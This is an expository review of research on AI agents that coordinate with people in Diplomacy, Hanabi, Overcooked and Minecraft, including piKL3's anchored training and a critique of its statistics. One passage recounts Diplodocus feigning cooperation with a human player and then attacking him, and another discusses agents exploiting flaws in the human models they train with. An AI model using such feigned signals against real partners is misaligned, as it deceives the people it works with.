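Three experts each reviewed 28 of the tournament games, seven per agent, without knowing which agent was which. Two judged Diplodocus-Low the strongest and one chose Diplodocus-High. Each expert said they would also most like to cooperate with the agent they had judged strongest. The expert who preferred Diplodocus-High called Diplodocus-Low "very weak", and one who preferred Diplodocus-Low thought Diplodocus-High would be unpleasant to work with.

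All three experts criticized BRBot's support orders. It offered support to nearly everyone, sometimes with orders that made no sense or gave its partner the advantage. This may be because it had practiced only with a clone, where a pointless offer does little harm and may happen to prompt a useful reply, but nobody tested this explanation. DORA started fights it couldn't win and, in one expert's view, misjudged what people were likely to do.

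Markus Zijlstra, another expert player, played against Diplodocus and helped develop Cicero (2022), which extended this line of work to the full game with negotiation in ordinary language. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) records his recollection that Diplodocus, when playing as Germany, traditionally a land power, built mostly fleets and left its border with France weak. This worked very well because most French players thought a naval Germany was no threat to them and didn't attack.

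In another game, Diplodocus played Italy and moved into one of Zijlstra's Austrian home centers, which players usually read as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported his units in ways that had no tactical use, which he took as an offer to work together. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Its signals were clear enough for an expert to read, but when players' interests conflict, an agent can use human conventions to betray a partner as well as to help one.

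## Human-anchored training and search in Hanabi

In Hanabi the two players share every point, so an agent has to read its partner's hints correctly and give hints that its partner will read correctly. Unlike Diplodocus in Diplomacy, it gains nothing by luring another player into a mistake. Hu, Wu and colleagues built a Hanabi agent called piKL3, which uses human data in three stages. They first strengthen a clone of human players, then train a best response to the strengthened clone while anchoring that response to the original clone. Finally, they add anchored search when the agent plays.

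| Stage | Model of the partner | Anchor | λ (in points) | Result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | The clone | The clone | About 1 to 10 | A strengthened clone | 500 GPUs for 42 hours |
| Two | The strengthened clone | The clone | 0.1 | An anchored best response | None given |
| Three | The strengthened clone | The anchored best response | 2 | A move in a real game | 5,000 simulated games per move |

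### The clone

The clone imitates two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. Hu and colleagues took every game from a certain period, about 240,000, including beginners' games and games that people threw away. They trained on 235,000 games, used 1,000 to decide when to stop training and kept 4,000 for testing.

Unlike the Overcooked clone, the Hanabi clone has a memory, because the meaning of a hint depends on what came before. The memory covers only what both players can see, so a search program can swap in different hidden hands without replaying the whole game for each one.

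During training, the program also shuffles the five colors at random, as in Other-Play, but here the purpose is to get more out of the data, since each game can appear in 120 versions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) had tried this in *Off-Belief Learning* on an earlier clone trained on data from the same site. Shuffling raised the clone's score when it played with a copy of itself from 19.93 to 21.01 in two-player games, and from 13.07 to 17.46 in three-player games, where they had less than half as much data.

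The 2022 clone appears to be the one from Jacob and colleagues' Hanabi experiments, since it has the same accuracy (63.6%) and the same score with a copy of itself (19.72). It may score lower than the 2021 paper's clone because that clone was chosen for having the highest score, while Hu and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the 1,000 held-out games peaked. Accuracy seems the better criterion for a human model, because a higher-scoring version doesn't necessarily play more like people.

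Hu and colleagues expected two problems with training an agent only with this clone. Most players in the data have intermediate skill, so the agent would get little practice with strong players. It might also learn to exploit the clone's arbitrary responses to hints that people never give.

### Stage one: strengthening the clone

In stage one, both players search on every turn. The search is almost the same as in Jacob and colleagues' Hanabi experiments and also uses 10,000 simulated games per turn.

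The network that predicts the player's hand does so one card at a time, from oldest to newest, and was trained on games that the clone played with itself. An exact calculation would eventually fail with human partners because it eliminates every hand that is inconsistent with the clone's way of playing. A person will sooner or later make a move that the clone would never make, which would leave the exact calculation with no possible hands, while the network would still produce a prediction.

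For each game, each player draws its own λ from one of four bell curves, centered on 1, 2, 5 and 10 points. Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 games this way and trained a new network to imitate them. The network also receives the center of the curve as an input, so they can later set it to play as it would at λ = 10 or λ = 1.

A game took about five minutes on one GPU, and the full set took roughly 21,000 GPU-hours. Training a network to imitate these games makes stage two practical, because the network chooses moves without any search. Reinforcement learning typically needs far more games than anyone could generate at about five minutes each.

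Hu and colleagues tested the strengthened clone at each setting, both with a copy of itself and with the agent that they later trained in stage two:

| λ setting | Score with a copy of itself | Score with the stage-two agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.81 | 22.99 |
| 5 | 22.06 | 23.10 |
| 2 | 22.36 | 23.20 |
| 1 | 22.66 | 23.34 |

Every setting scores more than 2 points above the original clone's 19.72, but imitation probably loses some of what search gains. When Jacob and colleagues ran a very similar search directly, with both players always taking the top-ranked action, it scored 21.98 at λ = 10 and 23.39 at λ = 1.

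The four settings' average scores are less than a point apart, and even the weakest scores about 6 points more than the average game in the data. Hu and colleagues describe the result as a model of players with different skill levels, but it covers only good to very good players who have human habits and seldom blunder. It does not model beginners who lose all three lives by the middle of the game.

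As in Jacob and colleagues' experiments, each player searches as if its partner were not searching. Hu and colleagues note that a sound version would let only one player search and record only that player's moves.

### Why the anchor stays fixed

Hu and colleagues designed stage one to run repeatedly. In each round, the newest model would play out the simulated games to improve the value estimates, but the anchor would remain the original clone.

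A little algebra shows what would happen if the anchor moved too. Call the clone's policy τ and assume for simplicity that the action values *Q* stay the same from round to round. The first round gives a policy proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. If this became the anchor for the second round, the result would be proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{2Q(a)/\lambda}$, and after *k* rounds to

$$\tau(a)\,e^{kQ(a)/\lambda}.$$

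This is the policy for an anchor strength of λ/*k*. Ten rounds at λ = 1 would constrain the agent about as much as one round at λ = 0.1, and with enough rounds the human data would matter only for breaking ties. With a fixed anchor, λ has the same effect in every round.

In Hanabi, one round was enough. The newest model in the first round is the clone itself, so the rule made no difference to stage one as Hu and colleagues ran it. It does matter in stage two, where they anchored the agent to the original clone rather than the strengthened one, which had already moved some way from human play.

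### Stage two: a best response with an anchor

Stage two takes the strengthened clone, freezes it and trains an agent to play with it. At the start of each game, the partner switches to one of its four λ settings at random. The agent learns by Q-learning, which repeatedly corrects its estimate of how many points will follow from each action. Let *h* be everything the agent has observed so far, *h′* the same history one step later, *r* the points scored in between, and γ the discount on later points. The correction moves the estimate toward a target:

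$$Q(h,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(h', a'), \qquad a' = \arg\max_{b}\,\big[\,Q(h',b) + \lambda \log \tau(b \mid h')\,\big].$$

The agent takes the greedy anchored choice as the next action *a′*, whereas ordinary Q-learning would take the action with the highest value. It also chooses its own moves this way, apart from some random exploration during training.

The penalty thus affects which action the agent expects to take, but the target doesn't subtract it from the score, so *Q* remains an estimate of Hanabi points for a player who tends to do what people do. Subtracting the penalty would also give the agent an incentive to avoid positions where it would later have to do something unusual.

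With λ at 0.1, the agent prefers an action that people choose ten times less often than the alternative if it is worth at least 0.23 points more. The threshold rises to 0.46 points for an action people choose a hundred times less often, and to 0.69 for a thousand times. Hu and colleagues chose a small value because the agent no longer has to predict people. They wanted the anchor to matter mainly between actions of similar value, where the estimates are least reliable and an odd choice is most likely to reflect a quirk of the training partner.

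This also limits the anchor's protection. A seemingly pointless hint would gain about a point if it reliably made the strengthened clone play a card that would otherwise go to waste. The anchor would stop the agent from giving that hint only if the clone gave it a probability more than 22,000 times lower than that of the best alternative. A network can assign probabilities that low to moves people never make, but nobody reports how often this one does. The anchor should be more reliable against the many small tricks that each gain a tenth of a point.

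The finished agent scores higher with the strengthened clone than the clone does with a copy of itself. The gain shrinks from 1.2 points at λ = 10 to 0.7 at λ = 1. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the agent's weaker anchor and to reinforcement learning's ability to improve a whole sequence of moves, whereas the search in stage one improves only the next move and assumes that ordinary play follows. They add that many rounds of stage one with a small λ would lead to the same policy, so stage two is in effect a substitute that needs less computation.

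### Stage three: search during play

Human partners will create positions that neither network has seen, and the agent's moves there can be arbitrarily bad. Players have only three lives, so a few such moves can lose the game. Stage three therefore repeats the search on every move of a real game. The program samples possible hands, simulates 5,000 games, and uses the results to adjust the agent's preferences among moves. In these simulations, the stage-two agent plays its own side, and a version of the strengthened clone without the λ setting plays the partner's.

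This stage anchors search to the stage-two agent, with λ set to 2. As in the games Jacob and colleagues studied, search with a fairly strong anchor mainly prevents gross errors. Hu and colleagues want this because those are the errors that a few simulated moves can expose. For example, the team loses a life as soon as the agent plays a card that doesn't fit.

Search can't correct every kind of error. It relies on the guessed hands, and a partner who means something unusual by a hint may lead the network to guess wrong. Search also simulates the partner with the strengthened clone. If stage two had produced a private code that works with that clone, the code would also work in the simulated games, and search wouldn't correct it.

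### The baseline and its score with the clone

For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained a best response to the original clone without an anchor, the method Carroll and colleagues used in Overcooked. This baseline averaged 23.19 with the clone.

That is a remarkable score with such a weak partner. The stage-two agent scores almost exactly the same, 23.20, with the strengthened clone at λ = 2, which scores more than 2.5 points higher than the original clone in self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest that the baseline may be overfitting by learning to exploit the original clone's peculiarities. Another possible explanation is that a skilled partner can rescue a weak one without exploiting it, for example by hinting in time to prevent a bad discard. The score can't distinguish these explanations, so the comparison has to come from games with people.

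### Single games with 56 players

In the first experiment, 56 people each played one game with piKL3, one with the baseline and one with a human expert, in random order. Hu and colleagues recruited these testers through Reddit, BoardGameArena's forum, Twitter, Facebook advertisements and two Discord channels for Hanabi enthusiasts, and paid them with $40 or $80 gift cards. The human experts came from a well-known Discord group, and each had played for more than 500 hours.

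The testers could not chat, and random usernames hid each player's identity. Both agents also waited before each move, longer when their options looked about equally good, so that their speed would not identify them. This setup properly tests zero-shot coordination in the broad sense. A team that lost its third life scored zero.

The table gives average scores with one standard error. The testers rated their own skill.

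| Testers | With a human expert | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

piKL3 and the baseline did about equally well, and Hu and colleagues say the difference isn't significant. Over 56 games, piKL3's teams scored 25 more points in total than the baseline's, but 20 of those came from a single game with a newcomer. Without the two newcomers' games, piKL3 averaged 17.4 and the baseline was within a tenth of a point of that.

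The abstract also states that piKL3 "outperforms experts" when playing with a diverse group of players. Its lead over the human experts is 2.64 points, or about 1.35 standard errors if the two sets of games are treated as independent, which would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. Since every tester played with all three partners, comparing each tester's scores across partners could be more precise, but the paper doesn't report such an analysis.

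The evidence that the agents are better partners than a human expert is stronger for non-expert players. The 40 beginners and intermediate players averaged 12.3 with a human expert, 17.5 with the baseline and 16.8 with piKL3. The agents' leads are about 2.4 and 2 standard errors, though picking out a group after seeing the results makes such figures look stronger than they are. If the finding holds, it suggests that knowing Hanabi very well doesn't help much with a partner who doesn't share your conventions. Hu and colleagues also note that advanced players don't particularly favor the standard two-player game and mostly play with people they know.

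Lost games probably account for most of these differences. The paper doesn't report how many games were lost, but the standard errors allow a rough estimate. The spread of piKL3's scores is about what one would expect if a quarter of its games ended at zero and the rest averaged 22 or 23. The same is true of the baseline, while for the human experts the estimated share of zeros is more than a third. Avoiding a third mistake therefore matters more in this test than any refinement in signaling. Stage three is meant to prevent such mistakes, so it is a little surprising that it didn't give piKL3 a visible advantage.

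Experts scored highest with other experts, averaging 23.14. That is 6.2 points (2.5 standard errors) above their average with the baseline and 3.9 points (1.7 standard errors) above their average with piKL3. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, which they recognize quickly. Experts also tend to play on other sites, so the BoardGameArena data contain relatively few of their games.

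Both agents scored far lower with the testers than with their simulated partners. The baseline fell 6.5 points, from 23.19 to 16.73. The stage-two agent scored between 22.99 and 23.34 with the strengthened clone, so piKL3's 17.18 with the testers is a drop of about 6. If the baseline had relied heavily on the clone's quirks and the anchor had corrected this, we would expect a larger difference between the two drops.

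### Repeated games with experts

Hu and colleagues thought that piKL3 might have an advantage especially with strong players, since stage one had given it stronger partners to practice with. In the first experiment, experts averaged 2.4 points more with piKL3 than with the baseline, but the standard error was more than 3. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. The experts earned $0.60 per point, or $15 for a perfect game, and knew which agent they were playing with.

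| | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid games | 111 | 113 |
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
| Perfect games | 22.52% ± 3.96% | 31.86% ± 4.38% |

piKL3's teams scored about a point more and completed 36 perfect games, compared with 25 for the baseline. The paper gives p-values of .097 for the average score and .058 for the share of perfect games. Recomputing them from the printed standard errors shows that both match one-sided tests, which look only for an advantage of piKL3. The usual two-sided tests, which allow for a difference in either direction, give about .19 and .11. A one-sided test is defensible when researchers have predicted the direction in advance, as they did here, but the paper should have said that it used one.

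These calculations also appear to treat each game as independent, although the same people played many of them. The paper doesn't give the number of experts, but there must have been at least 12, since nobody played more than 20 games. A few strong players could account for many of the perfect games with both agents. Every expert alternated between the agents, so comparing each expert's results with the two agents would remove these differences in skill. That might make the evidence stronger or weaker.

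Only the first game with each agent tests zero-shot coordination. By the tenth, an expert may have learned how to interpret the agent's hints. Experts averaged more in these repeated games than in the single games, by 4.3 points with the baseline and 2.9 with piKL3. Practice may explain part of the increase, but Hu and colleagues recruited the players differently and don't show how scores changed from one game to the next. Game-by-game scores would help show whether piKL3's lead was larger at the start, when human-like signaling should matter most, or after the experts had adapted to both agents.

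### Does piKL3 beat the baseline?

Hu and colleagues write in the abstract that piKL3 "beats" the unanchored best response, but in the body of the paper they more carefully call the results "strongly suggestive", which is still a bit generous for one-sided p-values of .058 and .097. The two agents tied with a mixed group of players, and the unanchored best response was slightly ahead with beginners and intermediate players. With experts, piKL3 did somewhat better in both experiments and on both measures, as Hu and colleagues had predicted. That is a good reason to run a larger study, but it doesn't establish that piKL3 is the better partner.

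If the advantage with experts is real, its cause is unclear. piKL3 differs from the baseline in its training partner, anchor and search during play, and the experiments changed all three at once. Training a best response to the strengthened clone without an anchor would show how much of the gain comes from practicing with a better player. Adding search to the baseline would show whether a few seconds of lookahead are enough to close the gap. Running the stage-two agent without search would test the anchored training on its own. Hu and colleagues write that they could not run enough games with people to make these comparisons.

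The anchor in stage two most directly tests human-regularized reinforcement learning, but it may also have had the smallest effect, given its weight of 0.1. Some of these comparisons would not have required people. For example, pairing the stage-two agent and an unanchored version of it each with a clone from a different set of players would have given some indication of the anchor's effect.

Hu and colleagues also left out agents trained without human data. They note that such agents score about 16 points with a similar clone (the best agent in *Off-Belief Learning* scored 16.76), while the baseline and the stage-two agent score about 23 with their human models. They consider the comparison unfair because their own agents had trained with the same partners they were tested with.

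Other researchers have had little chance to settle these questions. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, ran a Hanabi study with 241 people but had to leave out piKL3 because its model isn't public. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* criticizes the closed data and models in this field and builds its own human proxies by applying cloning and anchored reinforcement learning to games from another site, hanab.live.

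Siu and colleagues found that a team's final score only weakly predicts how much people like an AI partner. Measures such as the variety of the agent's actions and how rarely it makes an obviously bad move were better predictors. None of the agents in their study imitated people, so the finding may not carry over to piKL3. Hu and colleagues report only scores and perfect games, so their results can't show whether people find a human-like agent easier or more pleasant to work with.

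## What happens when the human model is wrong

Both Hanabi agents scored about six points less with people than with the simulated partners they had trained with. Some loss is unavoidable because no clone predicts people perfectly. How much an error lowers the score depends on the situation where the clone makes it and on what the agent learns from it.

### How much a small error can matter

Suppose a model of a person is nearly right, meaning that in every situation its action probabilities differ from the person's by at most ε in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences). For example, if the person steps left 90% of the time and right 10%, and the model predicts 89% and 11%, the total variation is 0.01.

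Now let the same agent play two games of *T* steps, one with the person and one with the model. While the two games are still identical, we can match their random draws so that the person and the model choose the same action with probability at least 1 − ε. By the end of step *t*, the games have therefore split with probability at most *tε*. The rewards at step *t* can differ only if the games have split, and then by at most $R_{\max}$, the largest reward per step (assuming that no reward is negative). Adding up the steps gives

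$$|J(\pi_A, \pi_H) - J(\pi_A, \hat{\pi}_H)| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\epsilon\,R_{\max} \;=\; \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,R_{\max},$$

where $\pi_A$ is the agent, $\pi_H$ the person and $\hat{\pi}_H$ the model.

An Overcooked test game has 400 steps. With ε at 0.01, the bound is 802 times the largest reward per step, which rules nothing out because even a team that earned the largest reward at every step would total only 400 times that reward. If one soup is the most a team can earn in a step, guaranteeing a prediction within one soup of the true return would require an ε of about 1 in 80,000. A tighter version, which uses the exact probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$ that the games have split by step $t$, still allows an error of 76% of the largest possible return. An agent trained as a best response to the model can fall short of the true best response by twice the bound, since the model may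 predict too high a return for the agent and too low a return for the true best response.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, prove a similar bound for discounted rewards, with $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ in place of $T(T+1)/2$. At γ = 0.99, the discount factor they use in training, the bound again allows the largest possible difference in return when the error is 0.01.

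These bounds are so loose because they assume that one unexpected action can ruin the rest of the game. This can happen, as it did when Carroll and colleagues' planner got stuck in a loop because its model was slightly wrong. But a cook who turns the wrong way usually loses only a second or two. If no single action by the person can change the expected remaining score by more than *c* points, the bound shrinks to *εTc*. With *c* at 5 points and ε at 0.01, the bound is 20 points, the value of one soup.

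Even this version requires a value for ε, which is hard to get. Designers measure a clone's accuracy on games between people, but the bound depends on its accuracy in the situations that the new agent creates. The usual measure, cross-entropy loss, is an average, so a large error in a rare situation may barely change it. It also includes people's own unpredictability, so a perfect model of somebody who tosses a coin to choose between two actions still has a loss of 0.69.

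### Agents that exploit the clone's mistakes

An agent that trains with a clone gets more reward whenever it finds a situation where the clone behaves differently from a person in a way that helps the agent. *Optimal Behavior Prior* points out that this gives the agent an incentive to seek out situations unlike those in games between people, which are the situations the clone has the least data on.

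Suppose an agent can choose among 90 familiar ways of playing and 10 strange ones. With people, the familiar ones all earn 100 points and the strange ones 90. The clone's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points for the familiar ways and 20 points for the strange ones. On average, the highest prediction will be about 105 points among the familiar ways and about 121 among the strange ones. Roughly nine times out of ten, the agent will choose a strange way and earn 90 points instead of 100. The clone is unbiased, so the loss comes entirely from choosing the highest prediction.

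An anchor can prevent this by penalizing strange play, but the penalty has to exceed the apparent advantage of the strange way of playing that looks best. That advantage averages about 16 points here. A weak anchor would only break ties among the familiar ways of playing.

The other repair is to let the trained agent play with people, add those games to the recordings, and retrain first the clone and then the agent. In the example, one round of games would show that the chosen way earns only 90 points. The agent might then switch to another overrated way, so the process could take several rounds, each with new human players.

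There is little direct evidence that agents exploit clones in this way. Hu and colleagues only suspected that their Hanabi baseline did. There is some evidence, though, that a clone improves when it is trained on recordings from the situation it has to predict. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) recorded five people building houses in Minecraft, in nine sessions alone and nine with an expert human assistant. A clone trained on the solo sessions had a loss of 2.15 when predicting what people did with the assistant. Training on the assisted sessions lowered this to 2.06, and training on both kinds lowered it to 1.99. Matching the data to the situation and doubling the amount of data helped about equally, though with five people such small differences may not hold up. The assistant was also human, and an AI assistant might lead people into situations that a human expert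 would not.

### Partners who adapt

People change how they play during a game, but an agent that has trained only with a fixed clone has had no chance to learn that its behavior can teach its partner something.

Suppose a person and an agent share a kitchen with two pots for 20 rounds. The team earns 4 points in a round if the person uses the top pot and the agent uses the bottom one, 5 points if they swap, and nothing if both go to the top pot. The person starts at the top pot but moves to the bottom one for good after two clashes. An agent that gives way from the start earns 80 points. An agent that insists on the top pot earns nothing in the first two rounds and 5 points in each of the other 18, for a total of 90. But an agent trained with a clone that always goes to the top pot learns to give way, because insisting earns nothing with that clone.

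The opposite mistake is worse here. An agent trained with a partner that always yields after two clashes would learn to insist, and it would score nothing with a person who never yields. A designer who isn't sure whether people will adapt might reasonably prefer the agent that gives way.

Carroll and colleagues' participants adapted to the self-play agents' habits. The experiments in *Optimal Behavior Prior* used simulated people, partly to keep adaptation from complicating the results, so they don't show what happens when people adapt to an agent.

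One way to fix the human model is to give it a memory. In the Minecraft recordings, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a clone with memory had a loss of 1.89 on solo sessions and 1.99 on assisted ones, compared with 2.13 and 2.12 for a clone without it. Memory can help a model predict how people adapt to a partner, but it also lets the model infer a person's skill from their first few moves. The improvement was larger on solo sessions, where there was nobody to adapt to. To learn how people respond to an insistent partner, a model would need recordings of people working with one.

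### Partners who want something else

People also have preferences that the game's score leaves out. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Distant Tomato, an Overcooked kitchen that accepts soups of three onions or three tomatoes. Either soup is worth 20 points, and a soup that mixes the two is worth nothing. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice.

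Fictitious co-play trains an agent without human data by having it practice with a pool of self-play agents and earlier versions of them. In one experiment, every agent in the pool had learned to cook only onion soup, so the trained agent did too. When its partner began a tomato soup, it added onions and spoiled the pot. Adding more self-play agents to the pool would not necessarily help, because all of them are trained to maximize the same score.

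Yu and colleagues therefore train partners that have goals of their own, a method they call hidden-utility self-play:

1. They write down events that a player might like or dislike, such as putting a tomato in a pot or picking up a dish.
2. They draw a random weight for each event. In Distant Tomato, for example, picking up a tomato from the dispenser is worth 0, 10 or 20 points to the partner. The sum of the weighted events is the partner's hidden reward.
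3. They train the partner to maximize its hidden reward while a second agent, which never sees that reward, maximizes the game's score.
4. They do this for 36 sets of weights and keep the 18 partners that differ most in how often they cause each event.
5. They add 18 ordinary partners, which are early, middle and final versions of six agents trained for the game's score.
6. They train the final agent with randomly chosen partners from this pool. It has a memory, so it can infer during a game what its partner is trying to do.

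A theorem in the paper states that some hidden reward can account for any fixed way of playing. This claim is weak on its own, because a player whose hidden reward is zero for everything has no reason to prefer one policy over another. The proof obtains a stronger result by adding a bonus for random play. Even so, the theorem doesn't cover people who adapt, and it doesn't identify which events a designer should include. If the list of events had included none involving tomatoes, the method would probably have produced few partners that favor tomatoes.

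Yu and colleagues then tested the agent with hand-written partners that were not in the training pool. They compared it with three other agents trained without human data, one of them by fictitious co-play. The table gives the highest score among those three.

| Kitchen | What the partner does | Best of three other agents | Hidden-utility self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato | Only puts tomatoes in pots | 23 | 278 |
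| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots half the time, otherwise delivers soup | 180 | 235 |
| Many Orders | Only puts tomatoes in pots | 283 | 318 |
| Many Orders | Puts tomatoes in pots half the time, otherwise delivers soup | 329 | 325 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves onions all over the counters | 89 | 108 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves onions all over the counters | 124 | 121 |

The difference is very large when the partner insists on the soup that the other agents never learned to cook, and small or absent in most other cases. Many Orders is another new kitchen, with three pots and three kinds of soup.

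The researchers also recruited 60 volunteers and assigned each to one of five kitchens. In a warm-up stage, the volunteers played freely with the agents and ranked them by helpfulness. The researchers then asked them to score as many points as possible. The free play was meant to bring out people's own preferences, because someone trying to score highly may adapt to whatever the agent does.

People ranked the agent trained by hidden-utility self-play as the most helpful by a clear margin. In the scoring stage, all the agents did about equally well in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but this agent did better in Counter Circuit and Many Orders. It averaged 383 points in Many Orders, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. In Distant Tomato, it correctly added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times per game on average, which the others never did. It spoiled such a pot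 0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. When people preferred onions, it scored about the same as the other agents.

The tomato results are good evidence that the method helps with unusual preferences. The higher score in Many Orders is harder to interpret. The agent took 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, which the other agents mostly neglected (1.3 to 2.0 soups). Ignoring a pot is a mistake whatever soup the partner likes, so the higher score may have come from practicing with more varied partners.

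The trained agent also still optimizes for the game's score, not its partner's goals. These can align, as when the partner likes tomatoes and the agent serves more tomato soup. But if the partner would rather arrange plates on the counters, the agent learns to score points despite what the partner is doing.

### Scarce data and averaged people

A clone trained on few examples must guess in most situations, and its mistakes accumulate over a game. More data from the same players would help with this, but not with the problems that arise when the recordings come from people with different habits.

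Suppose half of all cooks always walk clockwise around a kitchen and half always walk counterclockwise. A clone without memory will choose each direction on half its laps. Its probabilities match the recordings perfectly, but over ten laps it keeps to one direction in only 1 game out of 512, while real cooks always do. Training with this clone therefore doesn't teach an agent that a partner's first lap predicts the other nine.

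*Optimal Behavior Prior* addresses the shortage of data. A clone normally starts from random weights, which in effect assumes that people act at random, so it must learn from recordings even that onions belong in pots. This method instead starts the clone from the weights of an agent that already cooks well, trained by self-play across a set of about 10 trillion possible kitchens. The clone then only needs to learn from the recordings how people differ from a good player.

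The tests used a simulated human whose settings the researchers had fitted to real play or chosen by hand. It played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens, and the researchers trained the clones on half of this data. A clone that started from random weights served no soup in five new kitchens. The clone that started from the self-play agent served soup and scored much closer to the simulated human.

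Yet the two clones had nearly the same loss when predicting the simulated human's actions. People wait in about 55% of timesteps because the game runs faster than they do, and the simulated human waited about as often. A clone can therefore get a fairly low loss by predicting too much waiting. A model that ignores the kitchen, gives waiting a probability of 55% and spreads the rest evenly over the five other actions has a loss of about 1.41, compared with 1.79 for giving all six actions equal probability. A clone chosen only for its low loss may be useless as a training partner.

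The researchers then trained a best response to each clone and paired these agents with the simulated human. Best responses to the improved clones scored highest in almost all the kitchens, though sometimes only slightly. The best response to the ordinary clone scored lower than an agent trained by self-play, so a bad enough human model was worse than none. (Part of the trouble was that these clones received the full state of the kitchen, without the hand-designed features that had made cloning possible with so little data in 2019.)

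The simulated human was a favorable test for this method because it differed from a self-play agent mostly in being slow. A method that starts from optimal play and adds human faults should handle that difference well. It would be less useful if people followed a different strategy altogether.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) addresses the problem of averaging. It starts from Boltzmann rationality, a common model in which the probability that a person chooses a course of action grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose a commuter can take route A, B or C, and B is the shortest. If the commuter takes A for four days, the model still predicts B on the fifth, because it treats each choice of A as an independent mistake.

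They apply the same formula to whole policies instead:

$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return, and a higher β means people are closer to optimal. The person is assumed to stick to one policy, so each action is evidence about the next. In a simplified version of the commuter example, 20% of people habitually take A, 70% take B and 10% take C. People follow their habit 80% of the time and take each of the other routes 10% of the time. The predicted probability of A starts at 24%, rises to 57% after one day on A and reaches 80% after four.

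A real game has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a random vector along with the situation, and each vector produces a different policy. Training rewards both high returns and variety among the policies. They then generate thousands of games with these policies and train a second network to predict a player's next action from everything the player has done so far. The method needs no human data from the kitchen in question, but it does require knowing what people are trying to achieve, so it would start from the wrong assumption about a player who prefers tomatoes in an onion kitchen.

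In real human games on Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, self-play and ordinary Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as a clone trained on human data, even though it had seen each person play only the earlier part of the same game, which lasted less than three minutes.

The results for teamwork are weaker. Laidlaw and Dragan trained agents to work with policies drawn from their model, then paired them with a human proxy made by cloning. These agents consistently did better than agents trained with ordinary Boltzmann rationality, and nearly as well as a best response to a clone. However, agents that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not, even though the model's main appeal was that agents could learn a partner's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that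 agents with memory are harder to train. The proxy may also have offered little to learn, since a clone averaged over many players has weaker habits than any one of them.

Yu and colleagues found a sign of such averaging in the clones that Carroll and colleagues released. For each recorded game, they calculated the share of onions and deliveries each player handled. The clones' games covered only part of the range found in human games. Another response is to train a generative model that can produce many different partners.

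### Eight human models in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several kinds of human model by training an assistant with each. A person sees the plan of a house and builds it in a small Minecraft world. The assistant can't see the plan and must infer it, from more than $10^{400}$ possibilities, by watching what the person does. Both gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either does so incorrectly. Unlike the Overcooked agents, the assistant is trying to achieve the person's own goal.

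PPO, the algorithm Carroll and colleagues had used, learned to build little or nothing here. Guessing at an unknown plan mostly loses points early in training, so doing nothing looks safe. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next action, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. When a clone played the person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the clone's block placements and removals from 200 to 158.

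The eight human models were of three types. Two learned to build through reinforcement learning alone, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero, the self-play method known from chess and Go. Three were clones, trained on the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both. The last three used piKL, a method from chess and Diplomacy, to add search anchored to each of those clones. The table shows both reinforcement learning models, the clone trained on all the recordings, and the piKL model anchored to that clone.

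| Human model | Loss on solo sessions | Loss on assisted sessions | House finished alone after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with anchored search | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

The clone predicts single actions best but builds much too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulate. Adding anchored search makes the predictions slightly worse but brings the building speed close to a human's. With a weaker anchor, the model finished 82% of the house in 10 minutes, but its loss on solo sessions rose to 2.28. With a stronger anchor, the loss fell to 1.91, but the model finished only 65% of the house.

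To see which human model trained the best assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues tested each of the eight assistants with all eight models. On the whole, assistants trained with anchored-search models did best, and those trained with PPO or AlphaZero as the human model did worst. As with the clones that mostly waited, prediction loss was not the best guide to how useful a model was as a training partner. But three of the eight models used anchored search, which may have favored assistants that had trained with a similar partner.

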